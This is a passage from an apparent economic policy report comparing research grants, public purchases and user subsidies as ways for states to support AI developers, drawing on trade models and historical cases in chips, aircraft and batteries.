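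A home firm undervalues its research because it ignores what the other home firm learns from it, but it also overvalues the research because lower costs make its foreign rival cut output. If demand is a straight line, as in the example above, the rival's response makes a cost saving worth a third more to the firm than the direct saving. When the two industries are alike, the government should therefore subsidise research only if more than a third of the benefit spreads to the other home firm, and tax it if less does. Leahy and Neary cite evidence that this share is between 20% and 50%, so even the choice between a subsidy and a tax is uncertain.

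Other familiar recommendations also fail. If the two home firms plan their research together, they already take account of what each learns from the other, so the government should only tax the remaining overspending. Leahy and Neary also find that knowledge leaking to foreign firms can sometimes justify a subsidy, even when the government cares only about profits at home.

All this assumes that the government can also set the best export subsidy or tax. If it can't, the advice changes, because it must also use research support to influence the foreign rival. *Robust rules for industrial policy in open economies* (Leahy and Neary, 2001) finds that in this case, subsidising investment, including research, is nearly always better than taxing it. This holds whether firms compete on quantity or price, and whether the investment lowers costs or attracts customers. Export subsidies, by contrast,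 can be the wrong policy when firms compete on price.

This rule still holds when research leaks, provided the leaks are equally strong in both directions. In the first table, the foreign firm's profit is 400 both when there is no saving and when half of the saving leaks. If less than half leaks, home research hurts the foreign firm, which then does less research, and this helps the home firm because foreign research would have hurt it. If more than half leaks, home research encourages the foreign firm to do more, and enough of its results leak back for the home firm to benefit. The subsidy therefore pays in both cases.

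The rule can fail when knowledge leaks unequally between firms. Suppose a foreign firm is technologically ahead, so the home firm learns a lot from it but teaches it little. The home government may then do best to tax research at home, which encourages the foreign firm to do more research and lets the home firm copy the results. South Korean and European developers probably learn more from American research than American developers learn from theirs. Extra export profit may therefore be a poor reason for their governments to fund research, though they may have other good reasons, such as security of supply.

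Leahy and Neary make only modest claims for their rule's practical value. Their earlier simulations suggest that the best investment subsidy is likely to be small and to achieve only a small part of what an ideal mix of policies could. They also think special interests drive much of the support companies receive.

The rule compares research support with export subsidies, not with purchases by a state that uses the product. The service in the first example cost 800 and was worth 700, but these models include no comparable benefit. They give a cautious government a reason to prefer research grants over paying its developer to sell abroad, but they don't show that it should prefer grants over buying software its own civil servants need.

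### Racing a rival to a breakthrough

In the models so far, progress is a gradual fall in costs. *Industrial Policy in the context of Industry Lifecycle* (Baek, 2023) instead models an industry in which a breakthrough makes all the firms in one country much more productive at once. The breakthrough arrives after those firms have built up enough knowledge. A production subsidy attracts more firms, so they reach that point sooner.

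Baek compares a country that is catching up with one that is racing a similar country to the frontier. In his simulations, the breakthrough raises productivity by 50% and takes about ten years without help. He measures welfare for the whole population, including consumers and taxpayers.

| Policy | Best subsidy rate | Change in home welfare | Change in foreign welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country catches up with support | 37% | +10.1% | +2.1% |
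| Frontier race, only home subsidises | 30% | +7.1% | −2.0% |
| Frontier race, each chooses its own subsidy | 36% each | +10.1% | +10.1% |
| Frontier race, both agree on a subsidy | 56% each | +11.0% | +11.0% |

When only the home country subsidises in a frontier race, cheaper products and the earlier home breakthrough together raise foreign welfare by 6%. But foreign firms leave the industry, which delays the foreign breakthrough and lowers foreign welfare by 8%. The foreign country therefore has a reason to subsidise too. Baek suggests that this applies especially to AI, where companies need to accumulate data.

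Both countries then gain, whereas both exporters lost in the export contest. One reason is that Baek counts consumers in both countries, who benefit from lower prices and earlier breakthroughs. He also finds large gains for a country that is catching up, while a weak firm in the export model receives little support. These gains come mainly from the country's own productivity rather than from a rival's profits, so government spending can be worthwhile even if the country remains a distant second.

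A production subsidy resembles buying, because the firm gets more money when it produces more. Even so, Baek's results give little evidence on whether deployment or research matters more. Every firm in his model both produces and does a fixed amount of research, so a subsidy that attracts firms increases both. He also assumes that knowledge spreads freely within a country but doesn't cross the border. The 50% jump in productivity matches an estimate for South Korea's support for heavy industry in the 1970s, not anything measured for AI. With a jump of only 25%, the subsidy is more likely to leave the home country worse off in the catching-up case.

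A government may also want to slow its rival down. Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy*, study how it would do so when firms at home already do the right amount of research. In their model, a schedule of export taxes is enough if the government can commit to it in advance. The taxes make goods expensive abroad now and relatively cheaper later, so foreign firms expect lower profits from research and do less of it.

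This plan fails if the government can't commit to it. When it is time to make goods relatively cheaper, the government would rather keep prices high, and foreign firms know it. It therefore subsidises research at home, which changes future wages and interest rates in a way that discourages foreign research. This gives a government that can't keep long-term promises another reason to prefer direct support. Leahy and Neary, in their work on learning, also found that such a government should pay less for early output. But the purpose here is to hold back a rival, and the main model assumes that the rival's government does not respond. Bai and colleagues find that both countries lose if it retaliates.

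The model also assumes that technology doesn't spread between countries. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion*, find that if it does, a country would want to subsidise imports from places it can learn from. It might also lower its taxes on exports to a country whose progress benefits it.

There is some evidence that holding back a rival can slow progress at home. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, by Ma, Wang and Zhu, uses data on trade and patent citations to estimate the effects of American export controls on China. In their model, the controls slow technological progress in both countries. China receives much less knowledge from abroad, and the United States does less research.

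### Paying for effort or for results

A grant usually pays for effort, while a purchase pays for a result. Paying for results is useful when developers know more about their projects than the government does. Suppose each project costs 100 and a success is worth 200 to a ministry. Half the applicants have promising projects, which succeed 60% of the time, and half have unpromising ones, which succeed 20% of the time. Only the applicants know which kind they have.

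If the ministry pays the full cost of a project chosen at random, it spends 100 and gets back 80 on average. If it instead promises 170 for a success, a developer with a promising project can expect 102 and goes ahead, while one with an unpromising project can expect only 34 and stays away. For each project that goes ahead, the ministry then spends 102 and gets back 120 on average.

But the developer has to find the first 100 itself. If investors demand an expected 120 to compensate for the risk, the ministry has to promise 200, and its gain disappears. If the developer can't raise money at all, the promise achieves nothing. In that case a grant is more useful, perhaps paid in stages so that the ministry can stop paying if the work goes badly.

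Grants can also pay for failed research that others can learn from. A developer paid only for success has little reason to write up a training method that didn't work.

An advance market commitment also pays for results, and it deals with a bargaining problem. Suppose a developer spends 100 on a new product and then supplies 20 units to the state at a cost of 40 each. It needs a price of 45 per unit to break even. But once it has spent the 100, it would accept 41 rather than sell nothing, and a large buyer has a strong incentive to offer only that. A developer that expects this won't start. If the state has signed a binding promise to pay 45, the developer can go ahead and show the contract to investors.

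An advance market commitment gives a government some of the ability to bind itself that Leahy and Neary think it usually lacks. They note that a government able to commit to a rule, rather than a fixed subsidy, would always do at least as well as one that decides afresh each time. An advance market commitment is such a rule, because what the state pays depends on what the developer delivers.

The best-known example is for vaccines. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers received for early doses of pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. In return, the manufacturers agreed to a cap on the price of later doses. An AI contract could include a similar cap, so that a state that pays extra at first doesn't also pay a high price once it depends on the supplier.

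The state also has to decide whether to guarantee the price or the quantity. If it guarantees only the price, the developer gets paid when agencies choose to use the product, which is a useful test of quality. But the developer bears the risk that agencies won't adopt it for reasons unrelated to quality, such as slow approval. Guaranteeing the quantity removes this risk, but the state may end up paying for a service nobody uses.

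The main difficulty for AI is writing the specification. A chip has measurable properties such as speed and power use, which is one reason the British commitment for AI hardware is easier to write than one for a general-purpose model would be. Falling prices are another difficulty. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a price fixed two years ahead would be 25 to 100 times too high on delivery.

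A target that rises with the world's best model, as South Korea's does, can't become trivially easy. But a developer can't know in advance how much it will cost to reach, which makes it harder to raise money against a promise to buy. A narrower commitment would probably work better. For example, the state could promise to buy a service that sorts benefit claims with fewer than a set number of errors, at a fixed discount to the market price on the day of delivery. It would have to keep the test cases secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

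### Conditions that favour each route

| Question | Favours buying | Favours a research grant |
|---|---|---|
| What is the service worth to the state? | Nearly as much as it costs to supply, or more | Much less than it costs, or no usable service exists yet |
| What does the developer still need to learn? | Things that only customers can teach it, and it has few customers | Things it can find out by experiment |
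| What leaks more to foreign rivals? | Results of research | Lessons from deployment |
| Can the developer raise money? | Yes, especially with a purchase contract to show investors | No, or only at a very high price |
| Can the state describe and test the result in advance? | Yes | No |
| Can the government make a binding promise for several years? | Yes | No, but it can pay now |
| Where does the money come from? | Spending that the new service replaces | New taxes, which make a large purchase expensive |

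Which of these conditions matters most depends on the developer and the country. For an established developer, it is usually the value of the service, because the developer learns so little from one more contract. For a new developer, access to money may be decisive, since a company that can't pay for its first model has nothing to sell. The question about leaks matters mainly to a country that wants export profits.

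The state doesn't need to subsidise or buy work that the developer would have done anyway, though it may still want to buy the service for its own use.

The state can also subsidise first and buy later. It could give a new developer a grant for a first model and promise to buy a specified service if the model passes a test. With the grant, the developer doesn't have to raise the money elsewhere, and the promise gives it a reason to make something people will use. If the model fails, the state loses the grant but doesn't have to buy a service its staff don't want.

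## Who gains from a subsidised purchase?

A state can support developers by paying part of the bill when hospitals, companies or agencies buy AI services. The users get the money, but a developer can respond by raising its price. Economists use the term pass-through for the share of a subsidy that reaches users after sellers adjust their prices and terms.

Suppose users buy 100 − p units when they pay p for each, a unit costs 40 to supply, and the state gives users 10 per unit. If many companies compete and have plenty of chips, the price stays at 40 and users pay 30, so pass-through is 100%. If there is a single seller, it raises its price from 70 to 75. Users then pay 65, so only half of the subsidy reaches them. If several companies compete but together have chips for only 40 units, the price rises from 60 to 70. Users still pay 60, and the sellers keep the whole subsidy.

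Frontier AI resembles the last case while compute is scarce. A subsidy to users then works much like a grant to developers, but without the milestones a ministry could attach. Something similar has happened in housing, where Collinson and Ganong (2018), whom Xu and colleagues cite, found that more generous vouchers raised rents and did little to improve the quality of homes or neighbourhoods.

### When the developer can also restrict its model

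A developer can change more than its price. The model by Xu and colleagues, introduced earlier for its account of what customers learn, also lets the developer decide how easy its AI model is to adapt. It has an established developer, a rival, an application company and the people who use the application. The application company might sell a legal assistant, for example. It earns θ per unit of use and pays the developer a fee of w. It also chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the AI model, and each unit of effort brings one unit of use. The effort costs

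cQ² / (1 + η),

where c sets the general level of costs and η is openness, meaning everything the developer releases that makes adaptation easier, such as documentation, tools or weights. The application company earns most when

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c,

so a lower fee and greater openness both increase use.

In the first period, only the established developer has a model to offer. It chooses a high or a low fee and a level of openness. In the second period, a rival enters and charges the low fee. The application company's experience makes the first model cheaper to adapt again, and k measures the strength of this learning. But whatever the established developer released publicly also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. The application company stays only if kQ is at least η. The established developer therefore has three strategies worth considering.

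| Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Application company's later choice | Most profitable when learning is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | High | Full | Leaves for the rival | Weak |
| Defend | High | Restricted | Stays | Moderate |
| Dominate | Low | Less restricted | Stays | Strong |

Now the government pays the application company a small subsidy for each unit of use. The next table applies the paper's formulas to one of its illustrations, with θ at 5, c at 1, the two fees at 2.5 and 0.8, full openness at 1.5 and the subsidy at 0.5.

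| | Moderate learning (k = 0.06), no subsidy | Moderate learning, subsidy | Strong learning (k = 0.185), no subsidy | Strong learning, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Defend | Harvest | Dominate | Defend |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Fee minus subsidy | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| First-period openness | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Use in each period | 1.4, then 5.7 | 3.8, then 14.7 | 3.4, then 8.6 | 2.1, then 8.1 |
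| Established developer's profit | 7.9 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Rival's profit | 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Application company's profit | 13.6 | 40.1 | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Users' gain | 17.0 | 114.9 | 42.8 | 35.2 |
| Cost of the subsidy | 0 | 9.2 | 0 | 5.1 |

When learning is moderate, everyone gains. The subsidy makes immediate sales so profitable that the developer stops protecting its later business and opens its model fully. Most of the benefit comes from this openness rather than from the subsidy. In this illustration the gains far exceed the public cost, though Xu and colleagues don't claim they always would.

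When learning is strong, the developer would charge a low fee without the subsidy, to build up the application company's experience. The subsidy increases use at either fee, but each extra unit earns the developer 2.5 at the high fee and 0.8 at the low one, so the developer switches to the high fee. The fee rises by 1.7, more than three times the subsidy. The application company then uses the model less and learns less about it, so the developer must restrict openness to stop the company from leaving. The government spends 5.1, the developer gains 2.1, the application company loses 3.0 and users lose 7.5.

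This harmful outcome needs fairly special conditions. With these values, it occurs only when k is between 0.180 and 0.187, and everyone gains only when k is between 0.050 and 0.066. For the other values of k in the comparison, which go up to about 0.26, the developer keeps the same strategy and fee, so the application company gets the full subsidy. But that is partly because the model allows only two fees. A real developer could raise its price slightly, like the single seller in the first example.

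A government might try to prevent the harmful outcome by capping the fee or requiring openness, but if it did only one, the developer could still restrict openness or raise the fee, respectively. Xu and colleagues suggest looking at conditions that cover both, but do not settle whether developers would accept them.

### Subsidising the developer's compute

The state can also pay the model's provider instead of its users. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies a subsidy that covers part of a provider's computing costs. Several Chinese cities subsidise compute for companies that offer large AI models. Beijing spends 100 million yuan a year and covers up to 30% of a company's computing costs, while Shenzhen spends 500 million and covers up to half.

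In one economic model, two competing firms pay the same provider to fine-tune its AI model, which means training it further on each firm's own data. The provider also charges a fee whenever customers use the finished products. When the state pays part of the computing cost of fine-tuning, the provider cuts its fine-tuning price. Both firms then fine-tune more, their products improve and customers use them more. The provider's profit always rises, but the two firms can end up worse off.

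In one example, the AI model's base quality is 9, both measures of competition are 1, the firms' data-preparation cost is 1 and the provider's compute cost is 8. If the state pays half the compute cost, the provider's profit rises from 35.5 to 37.2, while each firm's profit falls from 5.3 to 5.2. Each firm earns 0.60 more from its customers after usage fees, but pays 0.46 more for fine-tuning and 0.24 more to prepare data. Customers gain 1.2. The subsidy costs 2.9, slightly more than the combined net gain of 2.6 for the provider, firms and customers.

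The firms gain too if compute is cheap enough. With a compute cost of 2 instead of 8, each firm's profit would rise from 5.2 to 5.4. Qian and colleagues find that customers always benefit, but that their benefit can exceed the public cost only if compute and data preparation are fairly cheap and the subsidy rate is not too high. (One passage of their policy advice recommends these subsidies when costs are high, which contradicts this result.)

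A government that subsidises compute to help its application companies may help their supplier more than the companies themselves. If the supplier is foreign, much of the benefit goes abroad.

### Public orders in a large private market

Even if a domestic developer gets the benefit, the support may not add much activity, because public AI contracts are tiny compared with the business of the largest developers. The company figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The third-quarter figure is from Bloomberg, as cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

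| Item | Sum | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| US defence agreement with Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Ceiling |
| First commitment under OpenAI's defence agreement | Just under $2 million | Legally committed |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Half-year accounts, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press report, unaudited |
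| Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI for compute | About $3.1 billion a month | Contract, once all capacity is available |
| All of Anthropic's agreements for compute, chips and data centres | Up to $807 billion over the coming decade | Press tally, partly conditional |

The full defence ceiling equals about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The Defense Department never spent all of it with Anthropic. It ended the contract after a dispute over how it could use the models, according to Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*. Even the EU's €10 billion ceiling for gigafactories would cover less than four months of Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI.

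These comparisons don't give the total public share of Anthropic's revenue. No single customer provided more than 10% of it in the nine months to September 2026, so no one government can have provided more than about $3.3 billion. But many agencies may buy through Amazon or Google. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), cloud providers handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue over the same period.

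Anthropic also held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. A grant to a company with that much money would probably replace its own spending.

### When public orders displace private ones

The earlier two-period example assumed that the state's order displaced no private customers. The state bought 20 units, which lowered the home firm's later unit cost by 6 and raised its later profit by 176 if nothing leaked abroad. Suppose instead that chips are scarce and 10 of those units come from capacity that would have served private customers. The firm then makes only 10 extra units, and if it learns equally from each, its later unit cost falls by only 3. It later sells 22 units and earns 22 on each, so its profit rises from 400 to 484, a gain of 84 instead of 176.

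The purchase costs the country 100 more than the service is worth to the state. Without displacement, the country still ends up 76 better off. With half the order displaced, it ends up 16 worse off, even if private customers at home value the lost units at no more than their cost of 40. During a shortage, they would probably value them more highly. On these figures, the purchase leaves the country worse off if displacement exceeds about 41% of the order.

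The developer can also learn less than before if a federal agency that doesn't share its data displaces a software company that did. A promise to buy for several years reduces these problems, because the developer can order more chips to meet the promised demand. Support can also displace the buyer's own spending. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Ricker-Gilbert and colleagues (2011), which found that subsidised fertiliser in Malawi partly replaced fertiliser that farmers would have bought commercially.

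### Who pays when the price is $1?

Whether OpenAI recovers the cost of its $1 offer to American agencies depends on what it can charge once they have built their work around ChatGPT. For example, an agency might accept a nearly free year instead of buying a similar service elsewhere for $2 million a year. If changing supplier after that year would cost $3 million for retraining, rebuilt software and new security checks, switching to a rival would cost $9 million over the next three years, including $6 million in fees. The developer could therefore charge almost $9 million for those years. The agency would save $2 million at first, but then pay almost $3 million more than the market price. If changing supplier cost only $500,000, the agency would come out about $1.5 million ahead.

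Competition gives agencies some protection, because developers that expect high profits later have a reason to offer bigger initial discounts. But a price of $1 can hardly go lower, so if the later profits are worth more than the free year, the developer keeps the difference unless it also offers something like free training. Agencies can also use several products at once, since all four of the OneGov offers described earlier would have cost an agency less than $3 in total.

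Some businesses already seem to be locked in. ITPro cites a survey of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software. In it, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service, though these answers are predictions rather than observed failures.

An agency can also come to depend on a model it never bought directly. The design software company Figma used Anthropic's Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies. In May 2026 it warned investors that the government's dispute with Anthropic could hurt those sales (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). At the national level, CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) warns that a provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power to protect national security.

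Contracts can make it easier for buyers to switch AI suppliers. In *The Smart Second Mover, Part II*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that European public buyers require standard data formats and documented interfaces, so that a hospital could replace the model behind its software in a day. That is probably optimistic, because even if a standard interface lets the hospital connect a new model quickly, staff would still have to test it on their own cases and learn where it fails.

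Easier switching can also discourage developers from offering low first fees. In Xu and colleagues' model, the developer charges a low first fee only because it expects the customer's experience to keep them from leaving. If that experience is just as useful with a rival's AI model, the developer may no longer have a reason to charge so little. A government that insists on being able to switch should therefore expect fewer $1 offers.

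## What happened with chips, aircraft, batteries and facial recognition?

Few people outside the AI developers can measure how much these companies learn from their customers, or how much of that knowledge reaches rivals. Older industries have longer records, and economists have estimated at least part of these effects in four of them.

### Chips: the government as first customer

In 1958 and 1959, engineers at two American companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Both companies paid for the work themselves. At the time, the armed forces were funding other ways to shrink electronics, including the Army's stacks of tiny modules and an Air Force project called molecular electronics. Neither became a commercial success.

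The government supported integrated circuits mainly by buying them. The Air Force used them in the guidance computer of the Minuteman II missile, and NASA used them in the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer. Weight and reliability mattered so much in both that $50 per circuit was acceptable. The economist John Tilton published the sales figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), where the government column covers space and other federal agencies as well as defence.

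| Year | Total US sales ($ million) | Sales to government ($ million) | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

The government spent about $400 million over the seven years, roughly half of all sales. It bought more every year, but private demand grew faster, so the government's share fell. Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output doubled between 11 and 12 times over the period, and the average price fell by about 23% with each doubling.

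These figures fit a learning curve but, as with AI prices, they can't separate learning from other causes. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) traced an often-quoted learning rate of 28% for chips to a similar comparison of prices and output, which controlled for nothing else.

The case that the government's purchases added to demand is stronger. In 1962 no private customer was buying chips, so the government's orders can hardly have displaced private ones. The Air Force also paid Texas Instruments to develop production methods, so direct support played a part, but a company needed orders to justify a production line.

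Some of the learning reached competitors because military customers insisted on it. They usually wanted a second company that could make the same part in case the first failed to deliver, so the first company had to share its design with a rival, usually an American one.

A government that buys frontier AI today is in a much weaker position, because its orders are tiny compared with a large developer's private sales. A closer parallel would be a new AI product that no private customer wants yet, such as a model that runs on very little power aboard a satellite.

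### Chips: how much rivals learned

Irwin and Klenow studied the memory chips that computers use for temporary storage, using quarterly sales for 32 companies and seven generations of chip from 1974 to 1992. The government had stopped dominating demand long before then, so their results concern learning in general rather than public purchases.

Chip makers improve with experience mostly by raising the yield, the share of chips that work. When a new chip enters production, up to 90% of output can be faulty, but a company with enough experience can bring that below 10%.

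The companies did not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that companies compete by choosing how much to produce, as in Brander and Spencer's model. A company's cost is then

price × (1 − market share / 1.8),

where 1.8 is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A company with 18% of the market has a cost equal to 90% of the price. (This cost is net of the future savings that the company expects from the extra experience.) They then tested how costs fell as a company, its domestic rivals and its foreign rivals produced more.

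Costs fell by about 20% on average each time a company's experience doubled. A company learned roughly a third as much from a chip made by a rival as from one it made itself, whether or not the rival was in the same country. Irwin and Klenow also found no evidence that Japanese companies learned faster than others, although many Americans at the time believed they did.

Suppose a company has made 10 million chips and its rivals together have made 40 million. If each rival chip adds 0.3 times as much to the company's experience as one of its own, its experience equals 22 million chips, and more than half of that comes from its rivals. If its government then buys 10 million more chips from it, its experience rises to 32 million and its cost per chip falls by about 11%. A foreign company that started in the same position gains experience worth 3 million chips, and its cost per chip falls by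 about 4%.

About 35% of the saving therefore leaks to each foreign rival. In the earlier two-firm comparison of a purchase and a grant, a leak of that size would mean the country gained about 42 from the purchase instead of 76. The purchase would still be worthwhile, but it would help every chip maker in the world. Irwin and Klenow conclude that such leaks don't justify favouring domestic over foreign companies.

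The advantage also didn't last. Experience with one generation of chips clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases, and each generation lasted three to five years. When the industry moved from chips with 16K of memory to chips with 64K, seven companies without earlier experience entered and five experienced ones left.

These estimates call for caution. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to allow for general technical progress, the average learning rate hardly changed, but for 1M chips it fell from 18% to about 1%. They also couldn't tell how knowledge reached rivals. Engineers may have taken it with them when they changed jobs, or companies may have sold it. If companies sold it, there is less need for a subsidy.

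*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields and costs rather than to production alone. It also finds that some of the knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed a process, and that the company loses this knowledge when production moves. A government that buys chips therefore gives the supplier an opportunity to learn, but the supplier still has to assign engineers to improve the process.

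Protecting the home market can have a similar effect to government purchases. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman simulated the market for 16K chips in *Market Access and International Competition* (1988). In their model, Japanese companies could compete abroad only because they had privileged access to customers at home. But Japan lost more from the policy than it gained, because its buyers paid higher prices.

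The United States later tried direct support. In 1987 the government and 14 American companies set up Sematech, a research consortium for chip manufacturing, and the Defense Department matched the companies' contributions. Federal support was due to end by 1997. *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) argues that spillovers may justify public support for such research, since a significant fraction of production knowledge reaches other firms. It also estimates that members cut their total research spending by roughly $300 million a year after joining, probably because they no longer duplicated each other's work. That may have been efficient, but it would not have met the goal of a government that wanted more research.

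The chip results don't transfer directly to AI. A developer can copy a finished model perfectly, so there is no production yield to improve. Developers learn from customers about data, software and products, and some of that knowledge may stay useful longer than experience with one generation of chips. Cursor, for example, can use the same records of programmers' work to train successive models. The finding about borders may apply better to AI. Goldfarb and Trefler report that researchers at Chinese institutions rose from 10% of participants at a major AI conference in 2012 to 23% in 2017, which suggests that AI knowledge was also spreading abroad quickly.

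### Aircraft: loans against contracts

European governments helped Airbus mainly with launch aid, a form of direct support. Launch aid is a loan towards the cost of developing a new aircraft, which the company repays through a charge on each one sold. If the aircraft sells badly, the government may never get all its money back, so it shares the risk of failure in a way that an ordinary lender does not.

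Boeing received more of its help through military and space contracts. In the 1950s it built one prototype that led to both the Air Force's KC-135 tanker and the 707 airliner. Boeing paid for the prototype, but the tanker orders gave it work and experience as it prepared to sell passenger jets. NASA and the Defense Department also paid for research that Boeing could use in civil aircraft.

The United States and Europe disagreed about how much this support was worth. Around 1990, a study for the US Commerce Department put European support for Airbus at about $13.5 billion. In response, a study for the European Commission estimated that American companies had received around $20 billion from military and space programmes over about 15 years. The two totals are hard to compare because the Airbus figure consisted largely of loans, while the American figure consisted largely of estimated benefits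 from contracts that had another purpose.

The 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe dealt with this by capping each kind of support separately. Its "indirect support" included research funding, which counts as direct support in this report.

| | Direct support | Indirect support |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Loans for developing a particular aircraft | Benefits to civil aircraft from publicly funded aeronautical research |
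| Limit | 33% of the aircraft's total development cost | 3% of the national industry's yearly civil sales, and 4% of any one company's |
| Repayment | Within 17 years, with interest at or slightly above the government's own borrowing cost | None |

The agreement also prohibited new subsidies for production. Under these rules, an aircraft that cost $10 billion to develop could receive $3.3 billion in loans. A company with $30 billion in yearly civil sales could receive research benefits of up to $1.2 billion a year.

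One cap applied to the size of loans and the other to the benefits of research. A $3.3 billion loan is worth less to a company than a $3.3 billion gift. If the company repays the loan in one payment after ten years with 5% interest, and a private lender would have charged 10%, the subsidy is worth about $1.2 billion, the same as one year of research benefits at the other cap. But loans were easier to measure, because officials could read their size from a contract, while someone had to estimate how much a military research project had lowered the cost of an airliner.

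The limits seem to have had some effect. Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik estimated in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (2004) that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement, which is consistent with the companies' costs rising by about 5% as subsidies fell. Airlines had therefore been receiving part of the support through lower prices.

The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004, and each side took the other to the World Trade Organization. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2011 that launch aid had given Airbus an unfair advantage and caused Boeing to lose sales. In 2012 it ruled against American support for Boeing, including research money from NASA and the Defense Department. The United States won the right to impose countermeasures on $7.5 billion of European trade a year, and the EU on about $4 billion of American trade. In 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend the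 resulting tariffs for five years. The countermeasure amounts measure harm to the other side's trade, so they don't show which kind of support was more effective per dollar.

The 2012 ruling also showed that calling a payment a purchase does not settle whether it is a subsidy. The Appellate Body found that NASA's research contracts with Boeing worked more like joint ventures than purchases of services. The prototype agreements between the US Defense Department and AI developers raise a similar question. But the WTO's subsidy rules apply to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service.

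In another study, *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (1988), Baldwin and Krugman examined whether public support for Airbus was worth the cost. They simulated competition between the Airbus A300 and the Boeing 767, with costs that fell as each company built more aircraft. In the simulation, Airbus would not have entered the market without public money. Its entry lowered prices for airlines everywhere but left the United States worse off, because Boeing's profits fell. Europe came close to breaking even, since the cost to taxpayers offset much of the gain to its airlines and passengers. The simulation covers one type of aircraft, so it leaves out anything Airbus learned that helped it build later ones.

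Early customers were important too. State-owned Air France was the first airline to fly the A300. In 1977 Airbus leased four A300s to the American company Eastern Air Lines for six months for free, and Eastern then ordered 23. OpenAI's $1 offer to American agencies is a similar strategy. Both sellers could afford the discount only because somebody else had financed the development.

Aircraft makers learn largely because their workers get faster at repeated tasks, so they lose much of that learning when workers leave. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) used Lockheed's records for the L-1011 airliner to estimate that the company lost nearly 40% of its production experience each year. At that rate, a company with the experience of building 100 aircraft would have the equivalent of about 60 left after a year without production. A government that buys one large batch and then stops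 may therefore lose most of the experience it paid for.

Frontier AI differs from aircraft most in how long a product lasts. An airliner can sell for 20 years or more, so its maker has time to repay launch aid from sales. An AI model may fall behind the frontier within months, so a government copying launch aid would have to collect repayments on the developer's later models too. Military and civilian customers can also share AI more easily than aircraft. The tanker and the 707 soon became separate designs with separate production problems, while a defence ministry and a bank can use the same model and both benefit from one improvement.

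### Batteries: subsidies for buyers

Electric cars are the clearest test of subsidies for users. Governments paid people to buy the cars, which increased demand for batteries from companies in China, Japan and South Korea. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 countries with about 95% of world sales from 2013 to 2020.

Battery prices are trade secrets, so the researchers worked backwards from car prices. A car's price covers the cost of the battery, the cost of the rest of the car, and the profit margins of the battery supplier and the carmaker. The researchers estimated the margins from how buyers responded to prices and how the two companies were likely to bargain, then used what remained to infer how battery costs had changed.

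They then had to separate learning from the possibility that efficient companies simply sell more. To do this, they looked at suppliers that happened to serve countries or car models with generous subsidies. These suppliers gained experience faster for reasons that had little to do with their own efficiency, so if their costs also fell faster, experience was probably the cause.

The first version of the study, from January 2025, estimated that a supplier's costs fell by 7.5% each time its cumulative output doubled. The revised version raises the figure to 9.2%. Both are well below the 20% that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. To halve its costs, a company has to increase its cumulative output about 145-fold at a rate of 9.2%, compared with about ninefold at 20%.

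Even so, experience accounted for a large share of the fall in costs, because output grew so much. Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the revised results, attributes 42% of the fall to learning and 34% to technical progress across the industry. The first version of the results attributed 35.5% to learning and 39.9% to technical progress, so the split is less certain than the finding that both mattered. Accounting for suppliers' patents hardly changed the learning rate, which suggests that learning in the factory was distinct from research.

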